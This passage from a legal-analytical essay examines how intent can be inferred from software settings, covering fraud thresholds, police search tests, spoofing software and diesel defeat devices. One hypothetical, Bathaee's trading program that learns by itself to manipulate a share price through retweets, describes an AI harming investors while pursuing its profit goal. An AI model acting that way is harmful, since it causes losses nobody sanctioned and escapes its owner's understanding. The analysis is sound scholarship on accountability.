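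A court that took this approach to the insurer would ask whether a reasonable company would have used the low threshold, given the error report and the alternatives. The manager's hopes would be irrelevant. The approach would also cover an operator who left the threshold at its default and never thought about it, a case that a search for purpose would miss.

Ayres and Balkin also explain why a person's state of mind matters in law. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that to convict someone of making online threats, the state must show that he understood their threatening character. Otherwise people might stay silent for fear of being misunderstood. Ayres and Balkin rightly reply that a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. But the people who would pay the damages can be frightened. A developer afraid of defamation suits might make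 its chatbot refuse lawful questions about politicians. Because a careful developer would not be liable for every false sentence, the reasonable-care standard limits this danger but doesn't remove it.

Their starting point can also be disputed, and they limit it to the AI programs that existed when they wrote. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents persisted in goals and developed their own strategies. It proposes a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person.

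### Opaque models

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering the problem of evidence. Investigators could sometimes read the instructions in older software to see what the programmer was trying to do. But a neural network learns from data, and its decisions come from thousands of connections that even its developer may not be able to interpret.

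Bathaee imagines a trading program that has access to a Twitter account and is instructed only to make a profit. It learns to retweet news before and after its trades. When a share price collapses, investors accuse its creator of manipulating the market. He can truthfully say that he never planned to do so, and nobody can find the program's strategy by inspecting its neural network. In another example, a judge follows sentencing recommendations from a system trained on past cases, and the system may have learned to use postcodes as a substitute for race. A constitutional challenge would require proof of discriminatory intent, but neither the judge nor the program has such intent.

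Tests of causation have a similar problem. In negligence cases, people are generally liable only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Bathaee argues that if the creator of a system can't predict what it will do, a reasonable person couldn't either. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, counters that courts would misplace responsibility if they excused developers because the exact path to an injury was new or obscure.

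Bathaee's argument is much stronger for strategies that a model discovers by itself than for settings that people choose. The insurer's fraud model may be impossible to interpret, but its threshold is an ordinary number, and the insurer can run the model on old claims and count the mistakes. The manager can therefore know that the system will freeze about 200 honest claims, even if nobody can explain why it froze a particular woman's claim.

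Bathaee doesn't want to abandon intent either. He rejects making developers pay for all harm regardless of fault, because they can't take precautions or buy sensible insurance against harm they can't predict, and only large companies could afford the risk. He proposes a sliding scale. When a person supervises the system, courts would still ask the usual questions about intent, and that person's blind reliance on a system they don't understand could itself be evidence of recklessness or wilful blindness. When the system runs by itself, courts would look at how carefully its owner tested, limited and monitored it. For the most dangerous uses, the owner might be liable even if they had been careful.

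### Punishment and crimes of intent

If courts looked only at the threshold, they would reach the same verdict on an insurer that was careless about honest claimants and one that deliberately withheld their money to force them to settle. Most people would condemn the second more harshly, and criminal law allows for this. Bathaee notes that tests of intent appear where the penalties are most severe. Without such a test, a court would have to punish careless and cruel people equally.

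Ayres and Balkin also suggest that the law should presume AI programs intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do. That would not help here, because nearly every threshold produces some foreseeable errors. If courts extended the presumption to the people who choose thresholds, almost every operator would "intend" to harm somebody, and courts could no longer use the word to distinguish operators who wanted to cause harm from those who didn't.

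Some crimes also make no sense without intent. If the plane owner's bomb fails to explode, it may do no damage, but he is still guilty of attempted murder because of what he was trying to do. A false statement on a claim form may be fraud or a mistake, depending on what the claimant knew and wanted. Or suppose the claims manager lowers the threshold to put pressure on honest people, and a colleague raises it before the system goes live. Nobody has lost any money, so a court applying an objective standard has very little to judge. But if the manager's plan was a crime, she may be guilty of attempting it.

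Ayres and Balkin would still judge a human user by her own intentions. In their view, someone who writes a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, acts with actual malice. The claims manager resembles that user because she is also a person telling a program what to do. By their reasoning, a prosecutor could still try to prove what she wanted, but would need evidence beyond the threshold.

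## What a threshold reveals about its setter's priorities

An investigator can learn something about the claims manager's priorities from the threshold she set, even if she left no memo and refuses to talk. Anyone who chooses a threshold carefully has weighed one kind of mistake against the other, and the investigator can calculate those weights with simple algebra. The result depends on assumptions, several of which often fail.

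### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a claim has probability p of being fraudulent. If the insurer freezes it, the freeze is a mistake only if the claim is honest, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. If the insurer pays the claim, the expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Freezing is cheaper when the first figure is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

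p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold that minimizes expected cost. It follows from a more general rule in Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. An investigator can also work backwards from a threshold to the setter's priorities. If the threshold is t, the person who set it treated a false positive as t / (1 − t) times as bad as a false negative.

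| Threshold | Cost of a false positive : cost of a false negative |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 : 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 : 1 |
| 0.95 | 19 : 1 |

The ratio rises steeply as the threshold approaches 1. It more than doubles when the threshold goes from 0.9 to 0.95, the certainty Meta reportedly required before banning an advertiser for fraud.

The formula gives only the ratio between the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Multiplying every cost by the same number changes no decision, according to lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich. An insurer that cares deeply about both kinds of mistake could therefore choose the same threshold as one that hardly cares about either. The manager's threshold may show how she weighed honest claimants against fraud losses, but not how much either mattered to her.

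### When the calculation goes wrong

Many models rank cases well but produce scores that are not true probabilities, a problem the online textbook chapter *Cost-Sensitive Learning* warns about. Suppose only 60 percent of the claims that score 0.9 are fraudulent. A manager who sets the threshold at 0.9 appears to think a frozen honest claim is nine times as bad as a missed fraud, but the system freezes borderline claims as if a frozen honest claim were only 1.5 times as bad. If she took the scores at face value, the 9 to 1 ratio still fairly describes her priorities, but it poorly describes how the system treats people.

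Even someone who knows what each mistake costs may have good reason to ignore the formula that turns those costs into a threshold. In a lending exercise from SLDS LMU, the stated costs imply a threshold of 0.75, but a substantially different threshold had the lowest cost when tested on data. An investigator who inferred the lender's costs from that second threshold would get them wrong.

The manager may also misjudge the harm. If she thinks investigators clear honest claims in two days, she will probably choose a lower threshold than a colleague who knows it takes six weeks, though both may care equally about the claimants.

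Sometimes staffing determines the threshold. An insurer with enough investigators for only 110 files would have to use the higher threshold in the earlier example, however it weighed missed fraud against needless investigations of honest customers. If fraud doubled the next year, the insurer would have to raise the threshold to keep the number at 110, and it would seem to have become more considerate towards honest customers. Someone chose how many investigators to hire, but that was a budget decision.

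An untouched default is even less informative. At 0.5, the formula implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, but the operator may never have compared them. Even if Bant is right that keeping a default for years is a choice, it is only a choice to leave the setting unchanged.

For questions of intent, the formula's most important failure is that it can't distinguish a harm the setter overlooked from one the setter dismissed. Suppose the insurer adds up its fraud losses and its investigators' wages but never thinks about claimants who miss their rent. The formula will show that it gave little weight to the harm of freezing honest claims, just as it would for an insurer that had considered the missed rent and decided that it didn't matter. The first insurer may be negligent, while there is at least a case that the second is reckless.

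### Average and marginal errors

A threshold reflects a judgment about borderline cases, but error reports usually describe the average case. Suppose a system flags 1,000 people and is wrong about 10 percent of them. Lowering the threshold adds 200 people, and the system is wrong about 40 percent of those. That 40 percent is the marginal error, the error rate among the cases that a change of threshold adds. The average error rate rises only to 15 percent, because there are now 180 errors among 1,200 people. A manager who sees only the average may not realise that the system was wrong about two in five of the people added by the change she approved.

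The investigator can make the same mistake as the manager by inferring a 9 to 1 ratio from a 10 percent error rate. The formula applies to the least certain cases, not to the average. By accepting the lower threshold, the manager added 120 correct flags and 80 wrong ones, so if she understood the trade, she treated a wrong flag as at most 1.5 times as bad as a miss. The same caution applies to the 10 percent error rate reported for Lavender, an Israeli military system for identifying suspected militants.

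Counting how errors change between two thresholds also avoids the problem of unreliable scores. In the insurance example, moving from the higher threshold to the low one catches 20 more frauds and freezes 150 more honest claims. If the manager saw both options and chose the low threshold to minimise the total harm from errors, she must have considered a missed fraud at least 7.5 times as bad as a frozen honest claim. Comparing the low threshold with having no system would give a minimum of only 2.5, because that comparison averages in the easy cases.

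Her ratio also has an upper limit. She could have caught the last 20 frauds by freezing every claim, but that would have frozen 9,700 more honest claims, so her ratio was at most 485. A range from 7.5 to 485 is not very informative. Each further threshold she considered and rejected would narrow it, which is a good reason to ask for the test results she had at the time.

### Estimating the thresholds police officers use

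Researchers have tried to infer the thresholds of people who never wrote one down. American police officers who stop a driver may search the car if they suspect it contains contraband, such as drugs or weapons. The economist Gary Becker proposed checking such decisions for discrimination by comparing hit rates, the share of searches that find contraband. If searches of Black drivers succeed less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

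Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show how comparing hit rates, the share of searches that find contraband, can mislead. In their example, every white driver has either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and every Black driver has either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. If officers search anyone above 10 percent, regardless of race, the hit rate is 75 percent for white drivers and 50 percent for Black drivers. The hit rates differ under the same threshold because a hit rate is an average over everyone searched, while the threshold is the lowest chance of carrying contraband at which officers will search. Comparing how often officers search each group doesn't solve the problem, because one group might carry contraband more often.

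Simoiu and colleagues therefore estimate the thresholds themselves, using a simple model in which an officer estimates, from everything he sees, the probability that a driver has contraband. He searches the driver if that probability exceeds a threshold, which depends on the driver's race and the officer's department. The probabilities for each group of drivers follow a bell-like or skewed curve with its own mean and spread. The search rate is the area under the curve above the threshold, and the hit rate is the average probability among the drivers above the threshold. The researchers then use a computer to look for curves and thresholds that would produce the search and hit rates in the records.

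Thresholds are hard to estimate because each group in each department has three unknowns (mean, spread and threshold) and only two observed rates. For 100 departments and four racial groups, that makes 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. Simoiu and colleagues cut the unknowns to 606 by assuming that race and department contribute separately to the mean and spread. They also used data from the other departments to inform the estimates for those with few stops.

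They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Drivers | Share of stops with a search | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for Black and white drivers are close, but the estimated thresholds are far apart. Under the cost formula, these thresholds imply that officers behaved as if missing contraband were about 6 times as bad as a fruitless search when the driver was white, and about 13 times as bad when the driver was Black.

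In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16 percent against 13 percent), so Becker's test would suggest bias against white drivers. The threshold test instead suggested bias against Black drivers, with thresholds of 6 percent for Black drivers and 9 percent for white drivers. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in nine states, with thresholds of 20 percent for white drivers, 16 percent for Black drivers and 14 percent for Hispanic drivers.

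### Why a lower threshold is not proof of motive

A court would want to know that officers used a lower threshold for one group before asking why. Simoiu and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which police search 71 percent of one group and 64 percent of another, with hit rates of 39 and 44 percent. Those figures are equally consistent with thresholds of 30 and 35 percent, which would disadvantage the first group, and thresholds of 30 and 25 percent, which would disadvantage the second. The second pair of thresholds fits only if officers can more easily tell guilty from innocent people in the second group. That could easily happen, for example if innocent people in the first group expect unfair treatment and act nervously.

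In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) accept that the threshold test, which Goel helped to invent, is sensitive to the form of the model. Their alternative finds discrimination only if officers search one group more often than another and those searches turn up contraband less often. They prove that this gives the right answer if one group's share of the people at each risk level either keeps rising or keeps falling as risk increases. This was roughly true in the lending, law school, bail and policing data they checked. In 2.8 million California stops, the test indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 of 56 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32.

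By this stricter test, the North Carolina figures for Black and Hispanic drivers still indicate discrimination, but those for Black drivers in Raleigh are inconclusive. The statewide finding is therefore fairly solid, but the exact thresholds are less so. *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (Yuan and Ye, 2026) gives another reason for caution. When Yuan and Ye ran the standard test separately on New York police stops in daylight and in darkness, it produced very different risk curves for the same racial groups, even though they used only stops from around twilight. They fixed this by requiring the curves to match and by not letting the threshold rise after dark, so their results depend partly on these assumptions.

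Even if the thresholds are accurate, the gap between them could have several explanations. Officers might accept weaker evidence when they suspect a more serious crime, and the North Carolina records don't show what they suspected. They may also search some people, such as those on probation, under a lower legal standard. Simoiu and colleagues tried to exclude such cases and the gap remained, with thresholds of 40 percent for white drivers and 8 percent for Black drivers. That makes differences in the legal standard an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out differences in the seriousness of the suspected crime.

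After Colorado and Washington legalised recreational marijuana, the estimated search thresholds fell for every racial group even though officers searched far fewer people. Not all the drops were statistically significant. Pierson and colleagues suggest that officers may not have adjusted to the new law and still treated some drivers as high-risk. Officers may also have turned to more serious crimes, or had more time for searches that were unlikely to succeed. Only the turn to more serious crimes would involve a change in what officers considered important.

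The threshold test assumes that officers judge the odds correctly, so mistaken beliefs can distort its results. An officer might apply a 15 percent threshold to everyone but overestimate Black drivers' risk, and rate a driver at 15 percent when the true figure is 7 percent. His records would look like those of an officer who knowingly applied a lower threshold to Black drivers. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) warn in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that researchers can mistake such errors for "taste-based" discrimination, which comes from a preference against a group. In their review of economic research from 1990 to 2018, fewer than 7 percent of papers considered inaccurate beliefs. The officer's searches could still be unlawful, since American police generally may not use race to decide whom to search, but the threshold wouldn't prove that he wanted to burden Black drivers.

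### Different aims behind the same behaviour

AI researchers have studied a general version of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program estimates a person's reward function from their behaviour. A reward function gives each possible action in each situation a score that represents what the person wants. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that a large set of reward functions can fit the same behaviour, even if the person always chooses the best action. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than another. They suggest choosing a reward function that makes the observed behaviour score as far above the alternatives as possible, but this doesn't prove that the chosen function is the right one.

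Thresholds have the same problem, since insurers with different priorities can choose the same one. Suppose two insurers each lose $900 whenever they pay a fraudulent claim. The first spends $45 on each investigation and counts every frozen honest claim as a $50 harm. The second spends $180 on each investigation but gains an average of $100 from every honest claim it freezes, because some claimants give up. Both do best by freezing claims with more than a 10 percent chance of fraud. At exactly 10 percent, paying a claim costs either insurer an average of $90, and so does freezing it. The first insurer's $90 is $45 for the investigation plus an average of $45 for harm to honest claimants. The second's is $180 for the investigation minus an average gain of $90 from honest claimants who give up.

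The second insurer has a purpose that the first lacks, but nobody could tell them apart by their thresholds. An auditor could tell them apart by examining their accounts or by waiting for circumstances to change. If investigations became free, the first insurer would lower its threshold to about 5 percent, while the second would freeze every claim. An insurer's response to one such change can be better evidence of its purpose than years of records at the same setting.

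This still assumes that both insurers are good at pursuing their aims. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It divides a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. It proves that any reward function fits any behaviour if we can choose the planner freely. The manager might want to stop fraud and be good at it, want the exact opposite and always pick the worst way to get it, or want nothing and follow a fixed routine. The last case roughly describes someone who never changes the default.

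Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help identify her aims. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. A program that describes a competent person with one set of aims needs only a few extra symbols to describe a perfectly incompetent person with the opposite aims. An explanation that treats her as following a fixed routine is about as simple as possible, because it only has to describe the behaviour. A realistic account, with human values and a long list of human biases, is probably more complicated than any of these. Watching her in more situations doesn't solve the problem, since a suitable planner can explain whatever she does.

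People nevertheless judge each other's aims every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, which they can't have learned from observation alone. Courts rely on such assumptions too, including Bant's view that a company rarely runs a system by accident for years. No juror would believe that the manager was trying to help fraudsters and failing every day, so the proof doesn't prevent a verdict. But it does mean that the threshold can support a finding of purpose only if the court also accepts some belief about how competent and well informed the manager was, and the other side can challenge that belief with evidence.

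The most useful documents are therefore those that replace an assumption with a fact. A calibration report shows whether the scores were real probabilities, and a staffing plan shows whether the manager had a free choice. A written list of costs is the most useful of all. In a credit example from scikit-learn, the programmer states that accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as turning away a good one, and the software then finds the threshold that minimises the total cost. An investigator who found such a file at the insurer would not need to infer the costs from the threshold, though she should still ask who chose the numbers and what they left out.

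## Software rules as proof of intent in trading and emissions cases

A threshold is weak evidence of purpose because people with different aims could choose the same one. Some rules are harder to explain innocently. Suppose the insurer's system releases a frozen payment as soon as the claimant hires a lawyer, even if no investigator has opened the file. This rule does nothing to catch fraud, since fraudsters can hire lawyers too, but it makes sense if the insurer hopes that people without lawyers will give up.

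This suggests that a rule proves purpose to the degree that it makes no sense without the forbidden aim. In terms of probability, the strength of the proof depends on how much more likely a person with that aim is to write the rule than a person without it. Suppose half of all dishonest insurers would use the lawyer rule, but only one in a thousand honest insurers would. Finding the rule then multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 500. If nine in ten dishonest insurers and six in ten honest ones would use a low threshold, finding one multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Courts don't have figures like these, but judges in several countries have had to make the same comparison informally.

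### Orders that a trader meant to cancel

Michael Coscia traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something, such as copper, at a set price on a later date. In 2015 an American jury convicted him of fraud and of spoofing, which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone accepts it. He received a three-year prison sentence and appealed.

In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) explained spoofing with the example of a trader who wants to buy corn at $3.00 a bushel when the price is $3.05. The trader places a small order to buy at $3.00 and then large orders to sell at $3.04, $3.03 and so on. Other traders think a lot of corn is for sale, and the price falls. Once he has bought at $3.00, he cancels the large orders. He can then do the same thing in reverse to sell the corn for more than he paid.

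Coscia's software could complete both halves of this trick in about two-thirds of a second. In one round it sold five copper contracts, offered another 184 for sale to push the price down, and bought five back at a slightly lower price. He repeated the process tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks in 2011 and made $1.4 million.

Cancelling orders is not a crime, and Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of theirs. The government had to prove that he already intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. The most direct evidence came from Jeremiah Park, who wrote the software and testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market.

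The software cancelled the large orders after a short time, usually within milliseconds. It also cancelled them if another trader accepted part of one, or once the small orders had gone through. Each of these rules could have an innocent use. A trader may withdraw an old order because the market has moved, and one willing either to buy or to sell might cancel one order when the other succeeds. Cancelling after a partial sale could limit the trader's losses, and Coscia testified that there was "less risk" that way. At times his large orders exposed him to as much as $50 million.

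The rules are much harder to explain together. Someone who offers to buy 50 contracts normally hopes that somebody will sell them, but Coscia's software withdrew its large orders as soon as anyone began to accept them. It also had a time limit, so it withdrew a large order almost immediately if nobody accepted it. Judge Ripple contrasted this with a "fill-or-kill" order, which an exchange cancels unless someone can fill all of it at once. A trader who uses one wants the trade and gives up only if it isn't available, whereas Coscia's software withdrew when the trade was available.

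His trading records pointed the same way.

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Share filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Share open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

His average order, counting both large and small orders, was also about 16 times the size of his average completed trade. For other traders, the ratio was between 0.91 and 2.64.

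The low fill rate on Coscia's large orders is stronger evidence when compared with the rate on his small orders. Caution, bad luck, or a market where almost everyone cancels could explain a low fill rate, but those explanations should affect his small orders too. An exchange's compliance director testified that traders usually placed orders of roughly the same size and had a single cancellation rate, so Coscia's two very different rates were unusual.

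A rule that makes no sense may also be a programming error. Coscia could hardly claim this, because his software had worked profitably for ten weeks. When investigators asked him before the trial why only the large orders had these protections, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed."

The appeal court upheld Coscia's conviction. It only had to decide whether a rational jury could have found him guilty on all the evidence, so the case doesn't establish that cancellation rules alone are always enough to prove intent. But Judge Ripple came close to saying so when he wrote that Coscia's rules, read together, "clearly indicate an intent to cancel".

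Spoofing is also unusually easy to prove from software. The offence is placing an order while planning to cancel it, and that plan was written into the code of Coscia's program. The insurer's threshold contains no such plan, so an investigator still has to work out whether anyone wanted honest people to suffer.

### Two ways of passing an emissions test

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union, a regulator has to approve it, based partly on a laboratory emissions test. Volkswagen's EA 189 diesel engine had software that recognised this test. During the test, the engine recirculated more of its exhaust gas, which reduced its emissions of nitrogen oxides to the legal limit. On the road it recirculated less and exceeded the limit.

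In a claim over this software by the buyer of a used Volkswagen, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held Volkswagen liable under a rule against intentionally harming others in a way that offends common decency (BGH, 2020). The court accepted that the company was entitled to seek higher profits, but objected to its strategy of making them by deceiving the regulator, with indifference to the law and to the consequences for buyers, whose cars the authorities could have taken off the road.

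Volkswagen's software had no plausible innocent use. The company had no reason to make its cars cleaner in a laboratory than on a road unless it wanted to mislead the regulator.

Eight months later, BGH's *Vorsätzliche sittenwidrige Schädigung des Käufers eines Diesel-Neufahrzeugs* (2021) dealt with a Mercedes that recirculated less exhaust gas in cool weather. Lawyers call the temperature range in which such a system works fully a "temperature window". The court assumed for the sake of argument that the window was illegal, but held that using it did not show the required bad faith, even if the manufacturer did so to save money.

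The main difference was that the Mercedes software didn't distinguish between a test and ordinary driving. In the same conditions, the car recirculated the same amount of exhaust gas on the road as in the laboratory. A temperature window may also help protect the engine, which the lower court had considered a serious possible justification. The buyer therefore had to show that people at the company knew they were using an unlawful device and accepted that they were breaking the law. This standard is close to dolus eventualis, but it concerns the illegality of the device as well as the harm it might cause.

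The BGH's distinction is sensible but rather rough, because the numbers matter too. The laboratory test took place at 20 to 30 degrees Celsius. A system that cuts back emissions control only below minus 10 degrees looks like engine protection, while one that cuts back at 19 degrees could serve as a crude test detector, though it treats every car at that temperature alike. In *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (2025), decided by the EU's Court of Justice, Volkswagen referred to earlier rulings on temperature windows of 15 to 33 degrees, not much wider than the test range.

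Software that recognises an emissions test doesn't always prove deceit either. A later Volkswagen engine, the EA 288, could also recognise the official driving cycle. According to the BGH's *Schadensersatzanspruch gegen Fahrzeughersteller bei Kauf eines Fahrzeugs mit unzulässiger Abschalteinrichtung* (2023), the German regulator knew about this function and did not recall the car at issue. Test recognition is much stronger evidence of deceit if the car would fail the test without it and the manufacturer has hidden it.

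The Mercedes buyer won another hearing because the lower court had ignored an important allegation. He said the manufacturer had told the regulator that a control map governed the recirculation, but not that outside temperature affected it. The BGH said that concealing this could be evidence that the people responsible knew the device was unlawful. A rule that looks innocent can therefore become stronger evidence of intent if its owner hid how it works.

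The buyer also argued that the manufacturer was now offering free updates to avoid an official recall. The BGH found that this was no evidence of what the company knew when he bought the car in January 2012. Bant would probably give more weight to a company's later response when deciding what its system was for, but a car buyer has to prove that the company was already acting in bad faith by the date of sale.

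### When the manufacturer has an explanation

The disputed rule in BGH's *Sittenwidrigkeit von häufig abgeschalteter KSR-Regelung* (2025) was harder to classify. It kept the coolant in another Mercedes at a lower temperature while the engine warmed up, which reduced nitrogen oxides. The function was always active during the official test but often switched off on the road. An appeal court in Naumburg saw no real difference between this and Volkswagen's software, because the manufacturer had chosen conditions that matched the test.

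The BGH sent the case back. It said that software which improves emissions control only during a test indicates deceit, but this function also worked on the road, so the appeal court should have considered the manufacturer's explanation. The manufacturer said that cooler coolant reduces emissions only under some conditions, that the limits depended on factors such as air pressure, outside temperature and engine load, and that in some of its vehicles the benefit was measurable only outside the official test. The BGH also said that "often" was too vague to show whether the function could be justified as engine protection.

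The higher court was right to require the lower court to consider the explanation, but the Naumburg judges had identified a weakness in the test of innocent use. A careful cheat can avoid software that directly recognises the emissions test and instead choose several ordinary-looking conditions that together describe it. Engineers can probably find a technical reason for almost any limit after the fact.

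A court can check such a reason against the software's settings. If the coolant function stops at the air pressure where it no longer reduces emissions, the explanation fits. If the function would still work well at much lower pressures, but the software switches it off just outside the test conditions, the manufacturer has more to explain. Records from the time would also help, since engineers who were looking for a physical limit should have measurements of it.

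### Damages for negligence

Since 2023, German buyers have been able to win some compensation without proving bad faith. In March of that year, the CJEU ruled that EU countries must give buyers a right to compensation if an unlawful defeat device causes them a loss. A defeat device is a part of a car's design that weakens emissions control in normal use in response to conditions such as temperature or speed. The law allows a few exceptions, including devices needed to protect the engine from damage and keep the car safe.

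Three months later, in its 2023 judgment, the BGH held that negligence was enough. The EU court had not discussed whether the manufacturer had to be at fault. The BGH still required fault because it found no basis in German law for holding a manufacturer liable to these buyers without it. However, it presumes that a manufacturer that installed an unlawful device was at fault unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

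This comes close to judging the setting rather than the state of mind behind it, but intent still affects the remedy. The Volkswagen buyer in the 2020 case had paid €31,490 and could return the car and recover €25,616. A buyer who can prove only negligence keeps the car and receives the difference between its price and its value with the device. German courts cap this amount at 15 percent of the price, which would have been about €4,724 for the same car.

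Manufacturers have often argued in their defence that they made an unavoidable mistake about the law. In 2025, the CJEU ruled that they can't base this defence on the regulator's approval, or on a claim that the regulator would have approved the device if asked. In one of the cars in that case, a Volkswagen update had removed the test-recognition software but installed a temperature window. The German court that referred the case thought this new setting was unlawful but did not show intentional wrongdoing.

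More recent decisions have kept to this approach. In March, BGH (2026) confirmed that a manufacturer claiming an unavoidable mistake must prove it. In June, Austria's Supreme Court noted in OGH (2026) that German law still leaves some room for that defence, but held that the regulator's approval can never free a manufacturer from paying.

Carmakers did much better in England, where they largely won the first stage of a group of diesel cases in July 2026 (Claims Journal, *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions*, 2026). According to a Norwegian news report, Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, the judge rejected most of the main allegations about 20 sample vehicles from five manufacturers. She found some breaches, and the court has yet to decide on compensation.

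### Whose knowledge counts

Coscia commissioned his software and used it himself, so the jury had only one person's intention to consider. In a large company, it is less clear whose knowledge counts. Under Bant's theory of systems intentionality, a court could find Volkswagen's intention in the software and the way the company used it. In its 2020 judgment, the BGH instead looked at what individuals knew. It held that if there is enough evidence that even one former board member knew of the plan, the company can't simply deny it and must give its own account of what the board knew.

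Companies that claim they made a mistake face a similar demand. In OLG München (2026), a Munich appeal court rejected a manufacturer's defence partly because the company had not said which of its people were mistaken. That seems fair, since a company that blames a mistake should be able to say who made it.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when a program makes a contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program written by one of its founders. If the program had too little market data to calculate a price, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut off the data. The exchange's software then forced some customers to buy ether from B2C2 at around the fallback price.

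Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew about it. The majority of the court reasoned that a program which always follows fixed instructions has no knowledge, so the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. They asked whether, between writing the program and the trades taking place, he knew that only someone making a mistake would accept the price, and whether he meant to take advantage of it. The majority found that he did not, so B2C2 won.

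That question closely resembles the test of innocent use. The fallback price had the ordinary purpose of protecting B2C2 when its program lacked information. Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. His approach deals better with events that nobody considered when writing the program, but it is less useful for deciding what anyone intended.

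Even the majority's longer period doesn't fully solve the problem of a setting that one person chooses and another keeps. Suppose the insurer's former claims manager introduced the lawyer rule to make people give up, and then retired. Her successor has never heard of the rule and leaves it running. Combining the former manager's purpose with the successor's conduct to find intent would treat two people as one.

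The American law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that the law should treat an algorithm's conduct as the corporation's own when the corporation controls the algorithm and seeks to benefit from it. He also suggests that algorithms can be part of a corporation's mind, much as a notebook might be part of a forgetful person's memory. Under this approach, the insurer couldn't escape responsibility just because one manager had replaced another. A court would still have to interpret the lawyer rule to decide what the insurer wanted from it.

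The successor's own guilt depends on what she learns and when. If a colleague shows her the low threshold, she may reasonably assume somebody chose it to catch fraud, but if he shows her the lawyer rule, she should at least ask what it is for. If she can't find an innocent purpose and keeps the rule anyway, a prosecutor could use it as evidence of her intent too, although she didn't write it.

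## Discrimination law: known unequal effects and rejected alternatives

Since the 1970s, American judges have heard cases about police forces, employers and school boards that, like the insurer's new claims manager, kept a rule after learning what it did. In these cases, they knew the rule disproportionately harmed one race or sex. A claimant can argue disparate treatment, which means proving that the decision-maker meant to treat people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Or she can argue disparate impact, which doesn't require intent and depends on whether the rule's owner can justify its unequal results. A cut-off score that is weak evidence of motive may still be most of the evidence she needs for a disparate impact claim.

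### Knowing about an effect and wanting it

Anyone who sues a government body under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection has to prove intent. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., challenged a verbal test that required a score of at least 40 out of 80. Black applicants failed it about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that this disparity alone did not violate the Constitution, although judges could infer a discriminatory purpose from all the facts, including the disparity. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought the line between purpose and impact was less clear than the majority suggested. He wrote that the best evidence of intent is often "objective evidence of what actually happened".

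A year later, in *Arlington Heights*, the Court listed the evidence that judges should look for, including the size of the effect, the history of the decision, the events leading up to it, any departure from the usual procedures or priorities, and the decision-makers' minutes and reports. A Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The suburb won, largely because it had zoned that land for single-family houses since 1959 and had followed its normal procedure. The Court added that it would have been "a far different case" if the suburb had suddenly changed the zoning when it learned of the plan.

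*Feeney* (1979), the source of the contrast between acting "because of" an effect and "in spite of" it, concerned a Massachusetts law that ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above everyone else who passed. More than 98 percent of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney got the second-highest mark in one exam but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. The legislators must have known that the law would disadvantage women, but the Court held that knowing this was not enough to prove intent. It conceded that when an effect is this inevitable, a judge can draw a strong inference that lawmakers wanted it, but called such an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". The wish to reward veterans adequately explained the law, which also disadvantaged the many men who had never served.

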